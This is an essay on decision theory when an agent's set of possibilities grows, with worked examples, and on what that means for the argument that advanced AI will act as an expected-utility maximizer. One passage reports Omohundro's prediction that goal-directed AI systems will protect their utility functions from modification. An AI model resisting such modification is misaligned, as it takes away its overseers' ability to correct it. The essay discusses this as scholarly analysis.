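# Decision theory under growing awareness and what it means for AI coherence arguments

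## Expected utility, exploitation and unawareness

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that can deliberate and act, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. In the standard version, expected utility theory, the agent ranks its options by how good their possible results are, weighted by how probable those results are. This requires a list of what might happen, which the standard theory assumes is complete before the agent chooses. Real agents seldom have a complete list. Partway through a plan, they realise that something could happen that they had never considered, which is called awareness growth. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have been working out how beliefs and choices should respond to it for about thirty years. Their work also matters for artificial intelligence because, according to the coherence argument, capable AI systems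 will act as expected-utility maximizers, since a clever opponent could exploit any other kind of agent.

### One decision, worked through

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, a cactus that has invaded Australia. She cares only about eradicating weeds and pests. She can release a moth without knowing whether it will eat the cactus, or she can keep putting all her resources into uprooting the cactus by hand.

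| | Moth eats the cactus if released | Moth does not eat it if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated | Cactus thrives, resources wasted |
| Keep uprooting by hand | Cactus thrives | Cactus thrives |

The columns are states, ways the world might be. The rows are acts, things she can do. Each cell holds the outcome (economists say "consequence") of that act in that state.

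She now needs two sets of numbers. Her probabilities measure how confident she is in each state; say 0.75 that the moth will eat the cactus and 0.25 that it won't. Her utilities measure how much she values each outcome. For illustration, give eradication 100, a thriving cactus 0, and a thriving cactus plus wasted resources −20. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over states, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome there:

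EU(release) = 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (−20) = 70

EU(uproot) = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0

So she should release the moth. Releasing it is better by a wide margin, since with these utilities it has the higher expected utility as long as she thinks the chance of success is better than one in six.

### Losing money for certain

According to the best-known arguments, people's confidence should obey the laws of probability and their preferences should behave like numbers on a scale because they would otherwise lose money whatever happens.

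An agent's beliefs can expose it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of an agent who is 0.51 confident in a statement and 0.51 confident in its denial. If confidence sets the price the agent will pay for a bet, it will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is false. It will then have spent $1.02 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1. A bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against any betting prices that violate the probability axioms but, with suitable limits on the bets allowed, not against prices that satisfy them.

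It is debatable how much this proves. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that the loss is certain only if the bets go ahead. The agent can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who reversed every bet would give the same agent a certain profit. The argument is more persuasive if one treats the loss as a sign that the agent has in effect priced a dollar at $1.02.

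The counterpart for preferences is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had not traded. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic with a job offer in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank outweighs the small loss in salary. But the academic prefers C to A, because the difference in salary between them is large enough to outweigh rank. The dean gives the academic A, then offers to swap it for C for $20. The academic accepts, then pays another $20 to swap C for B and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

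An academic who foresaw all three trades would take C and stop, so Gustafsson redesigns the trap to work on someone with foresight. In the new version, the dean announces the schedule of offers in advance. The academic, who holds A, can first pay $20 to keep it and end the meeting. If the academic declines, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if the academic declines that too, the dean will make a final offer to swap A for C. The academic prefers C to A, so would accept the final offer. Turning down B therefore means getting C, and the academic prefers B to C, so would accept B. Declining to pay the $20 therefore means getting B, and the academic would rather have A and be $20 poorer than have B. Foresight thus leads the academic to pay $20 for A, even though declining every offer would have kept it for free.

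Circular preferences are only one way to depart from expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
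- Independence: adding the same chance of the same prize to two options does not change their order.
- Continuity: no outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be worth taking.

Gustafsson finds what he considers compelling money pumps against violations of the first three, and something that falls just short of one for continuity.

He also adds the condition that the agent must know the whole set-up in advance, because anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader without having reasoned badly. A trader who knows of a possibility the agent has never conceived of is better informed in this way.

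### Learning from evidence

Agents also learn, and expected utility theory comes with a rule for that. Conditionalization is the Bayesian rule that new probabilities equal old probabilities conditional on what was learned. An agent that learns A, and nothing more, moves its probability for B to

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is greater than zero.

Steele and Stefánsson suppose that the conservationist expects a forecast of whether there will be a drought, which she thinks is as likely as not. Her probability that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.6 given a drought and 0.9 given none, so her current probability is the average, 0.75. When the forecast arrives, her probability becomes 0.6 or 0.9. With the utilities above, the value of releasing the moth then becomes 52 or 88, and she releases it in either case.

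Conditionalization is conservative in that the agent becomes certain of what it learned but keeps every probability conditional on it unchanged. A Dutch book argument, with bets spread over time, supports this rule too. Suppose an agent has probability 1/5 for T, 1/5 for S, and 1/2 for S given T. It is about to learn whether T is true, and it knows that if T is true, it will move its probability for S to 0.6 instead of the 0.5 that conditionalization requires. A bookmaker who also knows this sells the agent a bet that pays 10 cents if T is true, for 2 cents. The bookmaker also buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if S is true and is canceled, with the price refunded, if T is false. If T is true, the bookmaker then sells the agent a $1 bet on S at the agent's new price of 60 cents. The agent loses 2 cents whether or not T is true.

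| | Bet on T | Conditional bet on S | Later bet on S | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T false | −$0.02 | cancelled | never made | −$0.02 |
| T true, S true | +$0.08 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.02 |
| T true, S false | +$0.08 | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.02 |

The agent loses two cents in every case. The agent needs to have a plan for revising its beliefs, and the bookmaker needs to know that plan before the evidence comes in.

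### A possibility nobody listed

Conditionalization redistributes probability among possibilities the agent has already thought of. Suppose an agent is considering two explanations, X and Y, and is certain that one or the other is right, so P(X or Y) = 1. If it then thinks of a third explanation, Z, that is incompatible with both, it must give Z probability zero, because the probabilities of incompatible possibilities cannot add up to more than 1.

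Evidence can't raise the probability of Z above zero either, however much of it the agent gathers. For any evidence E with positive probability, P(Z given E) is P(Z and E) divided by P(E), which is zero because P(Z and E) is zero. If only Z could produce the evidence, the agent gave that evidence probability zero as well, so the formula would involve dividing by zero.

Before the agent thought of Z, it had no probability for Z, not even zero, because Z was not among the things it had opinions about. It now needs a new set of possibilities with probabilities over them, but conditionalization only produces new probabilities over the old set.

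The conservationist has this problem because her table omits the chance that the moth will become a pest and eat native plants. She thinks of it only when she sees a moth settle on a native plant. (Whether the new possibility splits her old states more finely or lies outside them depends on whether she had tacitly assumed the moth was harmless.) Suppose a new pest would reduce her utility by 300 units, and let q be the probability that a released moth becomes one. If her other figures stay the same, which is a large assumption, releasing the moth is now worth 70 − 300q, and it beats uprooting by hand only if q is below about 0.23. Her decision therefore depends on q, but her earlier probabilities don't determine it. She can't get it by conditionalizing either, because she had assigned no probability to the moth becoming a pest.

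The moth that Australians released in the 1920s wiped out the cactus, and the episode ended well, unlike some of the country's other attempts to control pests with introduced species. An agent can overlook something important and still be lucky, so a good result is poor evidence that the agent's list of possibilities was complete.

### What unawareness is, and what it isn't

Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, calls it a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information, and contrasts it with risk and ambiguity. Under risk, an agent can conceive of everything relevant and put probabilities on it, like a gambler at a roulette wheel. Under ambiguity, it can conceive of everything relevant but struggles to find the probabilities. An unaware agent cannot conceive of everything relevant. If the conservationist doesn't know how many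 moths will survive the winter, she lacks information, but she can still ask the question, guess at a range and send someone out to count. She could do none of that about native plants before the question occurred to her.

Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Some failures of awareness in this sense are profound. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, nobody deciding between hydropower and imported coal considered the effect on the climate, which was one of the best reasons to choose hydropower. Other failures are banal. The conservationist knew what moths and pests were but never connected the two. Even if this is just carelessness, it matters in the same way for choosing an act, since a possibility that is out of mind cannot affect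 the choice. An agent can also be unaware of possible acts, as the conservationist was of a targeted chemical treatment.

Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that being unaware of a possibility leads to different behaviour from giving it probability zero. Suppose someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and the seller offers three contracts that differ only in how they treat the lawsuit. Under contract 1 the buyer is liable. Under contract 2 the seller is liable. Under contract 3 the seller is liable, but the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit occurs. A buyer who is sure there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers 2 to 3, because contract 3 means paying extra for sure. A buyer who is sure there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 but prefers both to 1. Only a buyer who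 overlooks these clauses and has no lawsuit in mind is indifferent among all three. No probability can reproduce that indifference, since "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" cannot both have probability zero.

Dekel et al. (1998) also reject the zero-probability reading, using a different contract problem. Firms often prefer short contracts to long ones because the near future is easier to anticipate. A firm that gave every distant surprise probability zero would not have this reason to prefer short contracts.

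There is a more fundamental obstacle, which Schipper credits to the same three economists: a model with a single fixed set of states, of the kind economists normally use for knowledge, has no room for unawareness at all. The proof needs four assumptions about an agent:

- If it is unaware of something, it does not know that thing, and does not know that it does not know it.
- It never knows, of any specific thing, that it is unaware of it.
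- If it is unaware of something, it is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- It knows whatever is true in every state.

Suppose the conservationist is unaware of the pest possibility, and let U be the fact that she is unaware of it. By the third assumption she is also unaware of U, so by the first she does not know that she does not know U. But by the second assumption she does not know U in any state. "She does not know U" is therefore true in every state, so by the fourth assumption she knows it, which contradicts the conclusion drawn from the first. Describing her therefore requires dropping one of the assumptions or letting the set of states vary with what she is aware of.

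She can still suspect, in a general way, that she has missed something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes agents who suspect that their list has gaps from agents who have never considered the possibility. Only agents who suspect gaps can take them into account when they choose.

The same entry describes unawareness as a challenge to every existing theory of how one ought to choose, and illustrates this with the work of the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but he started from a given set of states and a given set of outcomes. He did not specify whether these sets contain everything logically possible, everything some outside observer has thought of, or only what the agent itself has thought of. If the theory is to describe how the agent reasons, the agent's own list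 seems to be the right one, but that list changes. It also limits how the agent can be exploited, because a bookmaker can only offer the agent bets on things it has heard of, and a dean can only tempt it with contracts it can compare. This raises the question of what happens to the case for expected-utility maximization when the list of possibilities keeps growing.

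## Stating the coherence argument and finding where it assumes fixed possibilities

Dutch books and money pumps began as arguments about how people ought to think and choose. Writers on AI risk have turned them into a forecast about machines:

1. A clever enough opponent can exploit any agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility.
2. Nobody will be able to exploit a sufficiently advanced AI system.
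3. So a sufficiently advanced AI system will act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

The phrase "as if" means that the argument doesn't depend on how the system works internally. The system need not store a utility function, as long as it makes the choices a maximizer would make. The forecast is attractive because one can make it without knowing how engineers will build the system or what they will train it to do.

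In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2017) defends the argument with a focus more on waste than on opponents. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with, though nobody set out to cheat her. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that some other strategy (here, not trading) does at least as well in every respect she cares about and better in at least one. If no set of relative prices for fruit is consistent with all her trades, then some rearrangement of those trades would have left her with more fruit. So an agent that wastes nothing it wants must behave as though it had consistent prices. Utilities are those prices, and similar reasoning about gambles brings in probabilities.

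Yudkowsky qualifies the conclusion. Perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, because considering every possibility takes too much computation. But if an AI system's lapses are too subtle for people to spot, people will still see a coherent agent. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Shah (2018) similarly argues that a superintelligent system could notice any failure of coherence that we could, but he then criticizes what others conclude from this.

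Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states the premises more exactly. He replaces the claim that opponents can exploit any non-maximizer with a claim about four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. In his version, the argument's defender claims that, for each axiom, a series of trades will inflict a guaranteed loss on any agent that violates it. If advanced AI avoids such losses, it satisfies all four axioms, and a theorem then shows that it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Bales adds that this conclusion is useful only if it helps people predict what AI systems will do.

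### What von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage proved

The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for a finite set of outcomes, Ω. A lottery assigns each outcome ω in Ω a probability. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u giving each outcome a number, such that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

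Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω), summing over every ω in Ω.

Only the scale of u is arbitrary. Multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant changes nothing.

The conservationist deciding whether to release a moth shows what each axiom contributes. Her outcomes, from best to worst, are eradication of the cactus, a thriving cactus, and a thriving cactus plus wasted resources. Completeness and transitivity put these outcomes, and all lotteries over them, into one ranking. By continuity, there is some chance p that makes her indifferent between a thriving cactus for certain and a gamble that gives eradication with chance p and the worst outcome otherwise. That p is the utility of a thriving cactus on a scale where the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0. With her earlier figures of 100, 0 and −20, p is 20/120, or one in six. Independence lets her substitute this gamble for a thriving cactus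 in any larger lottery. Every lottery then reduces to a gamble between eradication and the worst outcome. The overall chance of eradication in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance.

People most famously violate the independence axiom. Yudkowsky adapts an old experiment in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. In the example, a switch starts at A, and a coin toss decides whether the chooser gets nothing or gets to play. A player receives $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so the chooser pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin allows play, the chooser now prefers the certain million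 and pays another penny to move the switch back. However the coin lands, the chooser would have saved money by leaving the switch at A.

The story about the switch is not part of the theorem, which covers only agents that meet the axioms. The theorem doesn't establish whether an agent that breaks an axiom will lose anything, or whether an AI system will meet the axioms. It also takes the probabilities and Ω as given.

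Savage's theorem does without given probabilities. It starts from preferences over acts, which assign outcomes to states, and imposes these conditions:

- Ordering: preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, only the other states matter to the choice between them.
- State independence: the agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever states they occur in, leaving aside states it treats as impossible.
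- Comparative probability: which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- Non-triviality: the agent is not indifferent among all outcomes.
- Fine division: if the agent prefers one act to another, it is possible to cut the states into pieces so small that changing either act's outcome on any single piece will not reverse the preference.

A seventh condition extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent that satisfies all seven behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, using a single probability function over states and a utility function over outcomes. Again, the argument does not involve traders or losses.

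Savage's acts include many that nobody could perform. The conservationist's table has two states and three outcomes, so there are nine ways to assign outcomes to states. In one of them, the cactus disappears only if the moth would refuse to eat it. She has to have a place for this in her ranking anyway. (Her table is a toy in another respect too, since the fine-division condition requires infinitely many states.)

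### The dispute over completeness

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that writers on AI cite and argued that no theorem supports the argument's opening premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from axioms and do not involve loss. Dutch book arguments do concern loss, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs, and an agent whose beliefs obey the probability axioms can still have very odd preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky describes it as the real argument behind his informal examples. As Thornley states it, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that agents' preferences are already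 complete and transitive, so it gives no reason to think that agents will have complete preferences.

The coherence argument also depends on how many possibilities there are. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game with infinitely many options in which refusing to play is undominated but doesn't maximize expected utility under any assignment of probabilities. In one such game, someone hides a whole number and the player can name a number or refuse to play. A match costs the player $100 and a miss wins $1. No number dominates refusing, because each loses in one case. But if the player gives every hidden number some positive probability, those probabilities must add up to 1, so some numbers must be unlikely enough that naming them has a higher expected payoff than refusing.

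Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. One is indifference: someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so it needs an argument beyond the fact that an agent offered two things has to do something.

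One money pump targets agents with gaps in their preferences. An agent that holds the egg swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, and ends up a dollar poorer. The agent had no preference for or against either swap, so its preferences allowed it to make both but didn't force it to. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg refuses the egg minus a dollar.

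This rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows every offer in advance. Suppose the agent turned down A, and the rule now forbids B because B is worse than A. The agent would act against its preferences only if the sole alternative, C, were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so every option left after turning down A would be worse than A, and an agent that could see ahead would have kept A. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences may escape those too.

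Some defenders reply that Thornley has defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, covers results showing that an incoherent agent must be executing dominated strategies, but also results that map orderly decisions or beliefs onto a mathematical structure. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is of the second kind, and it bears on coherence whatever it is called. This is a fair point about terminology, but it doesn't repair the argument, which needs a connection between incoherence and loss.

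A better reply is that Thornley's agent will look complete from the outside. Once it has given up the egg for the album and refused the cheaper egg, an observer can say that it values the album at least as much as the egg. This is true of that episode, but it isn't true of everything the rule allows. Suppose the agent is first offered the cheaper egg or the album and takes the cheaper egg. Later it is offered the album or the full-price egg and takes the album. Neither choice breaks the rule, yet no utility function over the three items fits both, because the full egg would have to be worth no more than the cheaper one. After these choices the agent will never take the cheaper egg over anything it prefers to it, so its behaviour does settle down eventually. How much comfort that gives depends on whether the agent keeps meeting new options. (It may also have reasons for gaps that come from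 suspecting it has overlooked something.)

Thornley seems right that no theorem shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies maximizes expected utility without assuming completeness somewhere. It doesn't follow that useful AI systems will have incomplete preferences. Defenders of the coherence argument have reasonably asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with such preferences, but this request moves the debate from theorems to engineering.

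### Bales's objections

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour. He still rejects the coherence argument, and his first objection concerns continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of something dreadful, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This is strange, but the agent buys a lower risk with its penny, so there is no guaranteed loss. A system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people would behave like this, and it isn't clear that anyone could take advantage of it. This is a fairly small gap in the argument, and Bales allows that one could assume continuity to keep the model manageable.

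His doubts about whether AI will avoid exploitation weaken the argument more. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. With three directors, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z and a third Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because nobody uses these cycles to take their money or because voting has other advantages. An agent with exploitable preferences doesn't lose money through them until it meets someone who knows about them and has the means to use them. There are also easier ways to exploit an agent, which satisfying the axioms doesn't prevent. Fraudsters supply false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the person on the other side of the trade.

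Satisfying them also takes effort that could have gone into making the system better at finance, say, and exact maximization is computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in fine detail. Bales concludes that training will push AI systems towards unexploitable behaviour, mainly in situations they are likely to meet, but won't make them fully unexploitable. Yudkowsky claimed only that AI systems would look approximately coherent to human observers, so the two positions are closer than Bales's verdict that the argument "fails" suggests.

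### If any behaviour fits

Even if the argument succeeds, and an AI system does act as if it were maximizing expected utility, it might still do anything. For any policy, Shah defines a utility function U(h, a), where h is the history so far and a is an action. U is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore scores 1, the maximum, at every step. By this standard, a robot that constantly twitches is a perfect maximizer, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A".

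Even in the standard examples of money pumps, the victim need not be irrational. The academic who paid the dean $60 to end up with the original contract may have wanted exactly that sequence of contracts. Katja Grace makes a similar point in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*: nobody thinks an airline has exploited its passengers because they paid to fly away and then paid to come home. She replies to Shah that coherence still pushes agents towards goals, even if it doesn't guarantee that they have any.

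To rule anything out, the argument needs a restriction on what counts as an outcome. Alice's trades were a mistake if outcomes consist only of how much fruit she ends up with, but they may not have been if outcomes also include how she got there. Shah considers limiting utility to snapshots of the world at one instant. This gives the theorem some content, but it excludes things that people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay defending the axioms, proposes a more flexible restriction, under which an outcome contains all and only the information about the world, past, present and future, that matters to the agent's ultimate values. The agent can care about any features of the world, though not all of them, and must be indifferent between any two courses of action that lead to the same outcome.

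Defenders can also argue that grading a system on its results during training will tend to remove cyclic preferences. Levine mentions this argument, since reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with an explicit numerical reward, but he warns that a trained agent often doesn't adopt the reward as its own goal. He also points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. An observer testing whether a system maximizes utility therefore has to limit which beliefs, as well as which goals, they consider.

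Whichever restriction one prefers, it has to be set before observing the behaviour, because an observer who can add distinctions afterwards can explain any behaviour. But an agent that discovers new possibilities starts drawing new distinctions, and an observer who refuses to add them will misdescribe it. So the coherence argument gets its content from a fixed list of possibilities, which an agent with growing awareness doesn't have.

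### Four places where the list has to be complete

The coherence argument first assumes a fixed set of acts. *Why you must maximize expected utility* describes an ideal reasoner that works out what it would do in every conceivable situation and writes the answers in a lookup table, so its whole life becomes a single choice among tables. The essay presents this as an idealization, like a frictionless engine. But an agent whose awareness is growing lacks more than computing power. When the conservationist realizes that the moth could become a pest, her two states become four, because the moth may or may not eat the cactus and may or may not become a pest. Her three outcomes become five, because eradication and wasted resources can each now come with ruined native plants. The number of Savage's acts goes from 9 to 625, and before her realization she had no preferences about most of them.

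The same essay requires that an agent that prefers A to B when those are the only options must not prefer B to A once C is available. It tests this rule with the example of a manager who has decided to give Bob the same bonus as last year. Someone then emails to ask whether she can recommend anyone for a new project. Bob would love it, but she can't spare him, so she decides to make it up to him with a larger bonus. An option that she had never considered, and which she rejects, has reversed her choice between two old ones. The essay reconciles her choice with the rule by letting her care about the missed opportunity as a feature of the world, so the outcomes are no longer the ones she compared before. That works, but she could describe the outcomes this way only after the email arrived.

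In a Dutch book, a loss is "sure" if the agent loses in every possibility, which in practice means every possibility on somebody's list. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents and a $1 ticket on tails for 48 cents. A bookmaker can buy both for 98 cents and collect $1 if the coin lands heads or tails, so the agent loses 2 cents either way. If the coin lands on its edge, the agent pays nothing and keeps the 98 cents. Its prices are therefore incoherent if heads and tails are the only possibilities, but coherent if it also gives the edge a 2% chance. Yudkowsky avoids this problem in one of his examples with a bet that pays out on heads, on tails, and "if anything else happens". This makes the payout certain, but the agent now needs a probability for everything it hasn't thought of.

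A bookmaker also has to describe the bets in terms that the agent understands. A trader who knows that moths can become pests can't offer the conservationist a bet on it without mentioning it, and once the trader mentions it she is no longer unaware of it. She may learn more than that from the offer. As Yudkowsky notes, when an intelligent counterparty chooses to buy a bet on some event, this is itself a reason to think the event more likely. The pump or Dutch book that worked on paper can therefore stop working when someone tries to use it. (Bets that fall partly before and partly after a discovery raise problems of their own.)

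Finally, the argument compares choices made at different times. Suppose the conservationist pays $20 to order a crate of moths, sees a moth settle on a native plant, and pays another $20 to cancel the order. She is back where she started and $40 poorer, like the person who paid to move Yudkowsky's switch and paid again to move it back. Their payments look much the same, but the person at the switch knew about both prizes and the coin from the beginning, and preferred different settings before and after an outcome that was fully expected. The conservationist changed her mind because of a possibility that had not been on her list. Calling her exploitable would mean judging her first payment by preferences she formed only after discovering that possibility.

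Levine's formal model of an agent shows how easily a model can omit this difference. It has finite sets of states, observations and actions, and the agent updates its beliefs about the current state while its account of how the world works stays fixed. Levine calls this somewhat unrealistic, since real agents also revise that account, but sets the complication aside.

### Three things "it maximizes expected utility" could mean

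For an agent with a fixed list of possibilities, it hardly matters which of these claims one has in mind. For a growing agent, they come apart:

- Maximizing at each moment: the agent always picks the act with the highest expected utility, going by what it is aware of at the time.
- A single lifelong fit: one utility function and one prior, meaning one starting assignment of probabilities, fit everything the agent does before and after every discovery.
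- Forecasting from the present: an observer who knows the agent's present utility function can predict what it will do later.

The conservationist maximizes expected value at each moment. She chose to release the moth when that was the better act in her table. Now that she has thought of pests, releasing it is worth 70 − 300q, where q is the chance of a pest. If she puts q at 0.5, releasing it is worth −80, and she goes back to uprooting.

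A single fit is available for her as well. An observer could say that she gave pests a 10% chance all along, which made releasing the moth worth 40, and that seeing the moth on a native plant raised the chance to 50%. This reproduces both decisions, although she had no opinion about pests when she made the first one. Such a fit isn't always possible. Schipper's buyer, who had no lawsuit in mind, was also maximizing at that moment, since the three contracts were equally good on his own list, but no probability for a lawsuit fits his indifference. An observer could still explain it by giving the buyer a special fondness for signing certain contracts, but any behaviour can be explained if such preferences are allowed.

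Forecasting behaviour takes more than finding utilities and probabilities that fit it. Someone who knew all of the conservationist's original utilities and probabilities could have predicted that she would release the moth, but not that she would change her mind. Her original ones did not include the loss of 300 units or the probability q. An observer could add these later to explain her behaviour, but to predict it, the observer would have needed to know what she was going to notice and what utility and probability she would give it.

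Shah discusses a well-known argument about AI risk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who predicts that AI systems with goals will turn those goals into utility functions and then protect them from modification. Shah objects that Omohundro assumes the goals at the outset. Awareness growth raises a different problem, because a utility function over the old outcomes is undefined for a new one. A system determined to keep its utility function unchanged would still have to decide what the new outcome is worth, and it could choose more than one value without changing any of the old ones.

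## Describing how the possibilities have grown

To judge how an agent responded to a discovery, an analyst needs to list what the agent could conceive of before the discovery and what it can conceive of now. The analyst can often represent the same discovery in these lists in more than one way, and that choice determines what the agent's old probabilities and utilities were about.

### Building states out of acts and outcomes

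Savage took the states as given. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build them from the acts and outcomes that the agent already knows about. In their construction, a state assigns one outcome to every available act, so anyone who knew the true state would know what each act would lead to. The number of states is the number of outcomes raised to the power of the number of acts. Two acts and two outcomes, x and y, give four:

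| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 leads to | x | y | x | y |
| Act 2 leads to | x | x | y | y |

If the agent discovers a third act, each old state splits in two, making 2³ = 8 states. State 1, in which both acts lead to x, splits into one state in which act 3 also leads to x and another in which it leads to y. Enrico Fermi's artificial nuclear chain reaction in 1942 was a discovery of this kind. People already knew about electricity and explosions, and the reaction was a new way of producing them.

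If the agent discovers a third outcome, z, instead of a third act, there are 3² = 9 states. The four old states are unchanged. Of the five new ones, two are states in which only act 1 leads to z, two are states in which only act 2 does, and one is a state in which both do. For example, when Columbus set out for India, he presumably considered drowning, turning back and arriving, but he could not have considered reaching a continent he didn't know existed.

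The agent may also discover a link it had thought impossible between a known act and a known outcome. To describe this, Karni and Vierø separate the conceivable states, which are all the combinations, from the feasible ones, which the agent gives positive probability. An agent that is sure act 2 never leads to y rules out states 3 and 4. If it then learns that act 2 can lead to y, it has to make them feasible again. The number of conceivable states stays at four, but conditionalization can't make this change because it never raises a probability from zero.

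Their example of a new link comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The example fits the definition poorly. The construction makes every pairing of a known act with a known outcome conceivable, so it treats the doctors as having considered that the bowls might spread fever and dismissed the idea. The idea probably never occurred to them. The conservationist example has the same problem if ruined native plants were already on her list of outcomes. Under the construction, she would have given them probability zero, and the example of the lawsuit contracts showed that this can lead to different choices than never having thought of something. The construction handles unknown acts and outcomes well, but not a failure to connect a known act with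 a known outcome.

Karni and Vierø assume that at every stage the agent has complete preferences over all the ways of assigning outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, to states. The number of assignments grows quickly, as it did in the conservationist's table. Even without lotteries, there are 16 assignments when there are four states. Adding a third act raises the number to 256, and adding a third outcome instead raises it to 19,683.

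### Expansion and refinement

Steele and Stefánsson classify discoveries by what happens to the old possibilities. In their example, a tenant who wants to make ends meet is deciding whether to keep renting or buy an apartment. At first the tenant wonders only whether the rent will go up. Then the tenant realizes that the landlord might sell. Finally the tenant hears that interest rates may rise, which matters only to someone who has bought.

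| What the tenant has thought of | Possibilities if renting | Possibilities if buying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rent | Rent higher; rent same or lower | Rent higher; rent same or lower | 4 |
| A sale as well | The same two; rental apartment sold | The same two; rental apartment sold | 6 |
| Interest rates as well | The same three | Each of the three, with interest either higher or not | 9 |

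The step from four possibilities to six is an expansion. A sale is inconsistent with everything the tenant had considered, because a sold apartment is not available at any rent. The step from six to nine is a refinement, because it splits existing possibilities.

Their formal definitions start with basic propositions, such as "buy" and "rent higher". A possibility is a combination of these that the agent considers consistent, and its length is the number of basic propositions that are true in it. In an expansion, the agent gains possibilities and none of them gets longer. In a refinement, the agent gains possibilities and at least some get longer. For example, "buy, rent higher" becomes "buy, rent higher, interest higher". They add that a pure refinement changes every old possibility. Strictly, their own table doesn't meet this condition, because the three renting possibilities are unchanged.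 Splitting those too would give 12 possibilities. A new act in Karni and Vierø's construction is a refinement by these definitions, and a new outcome is an expansion.

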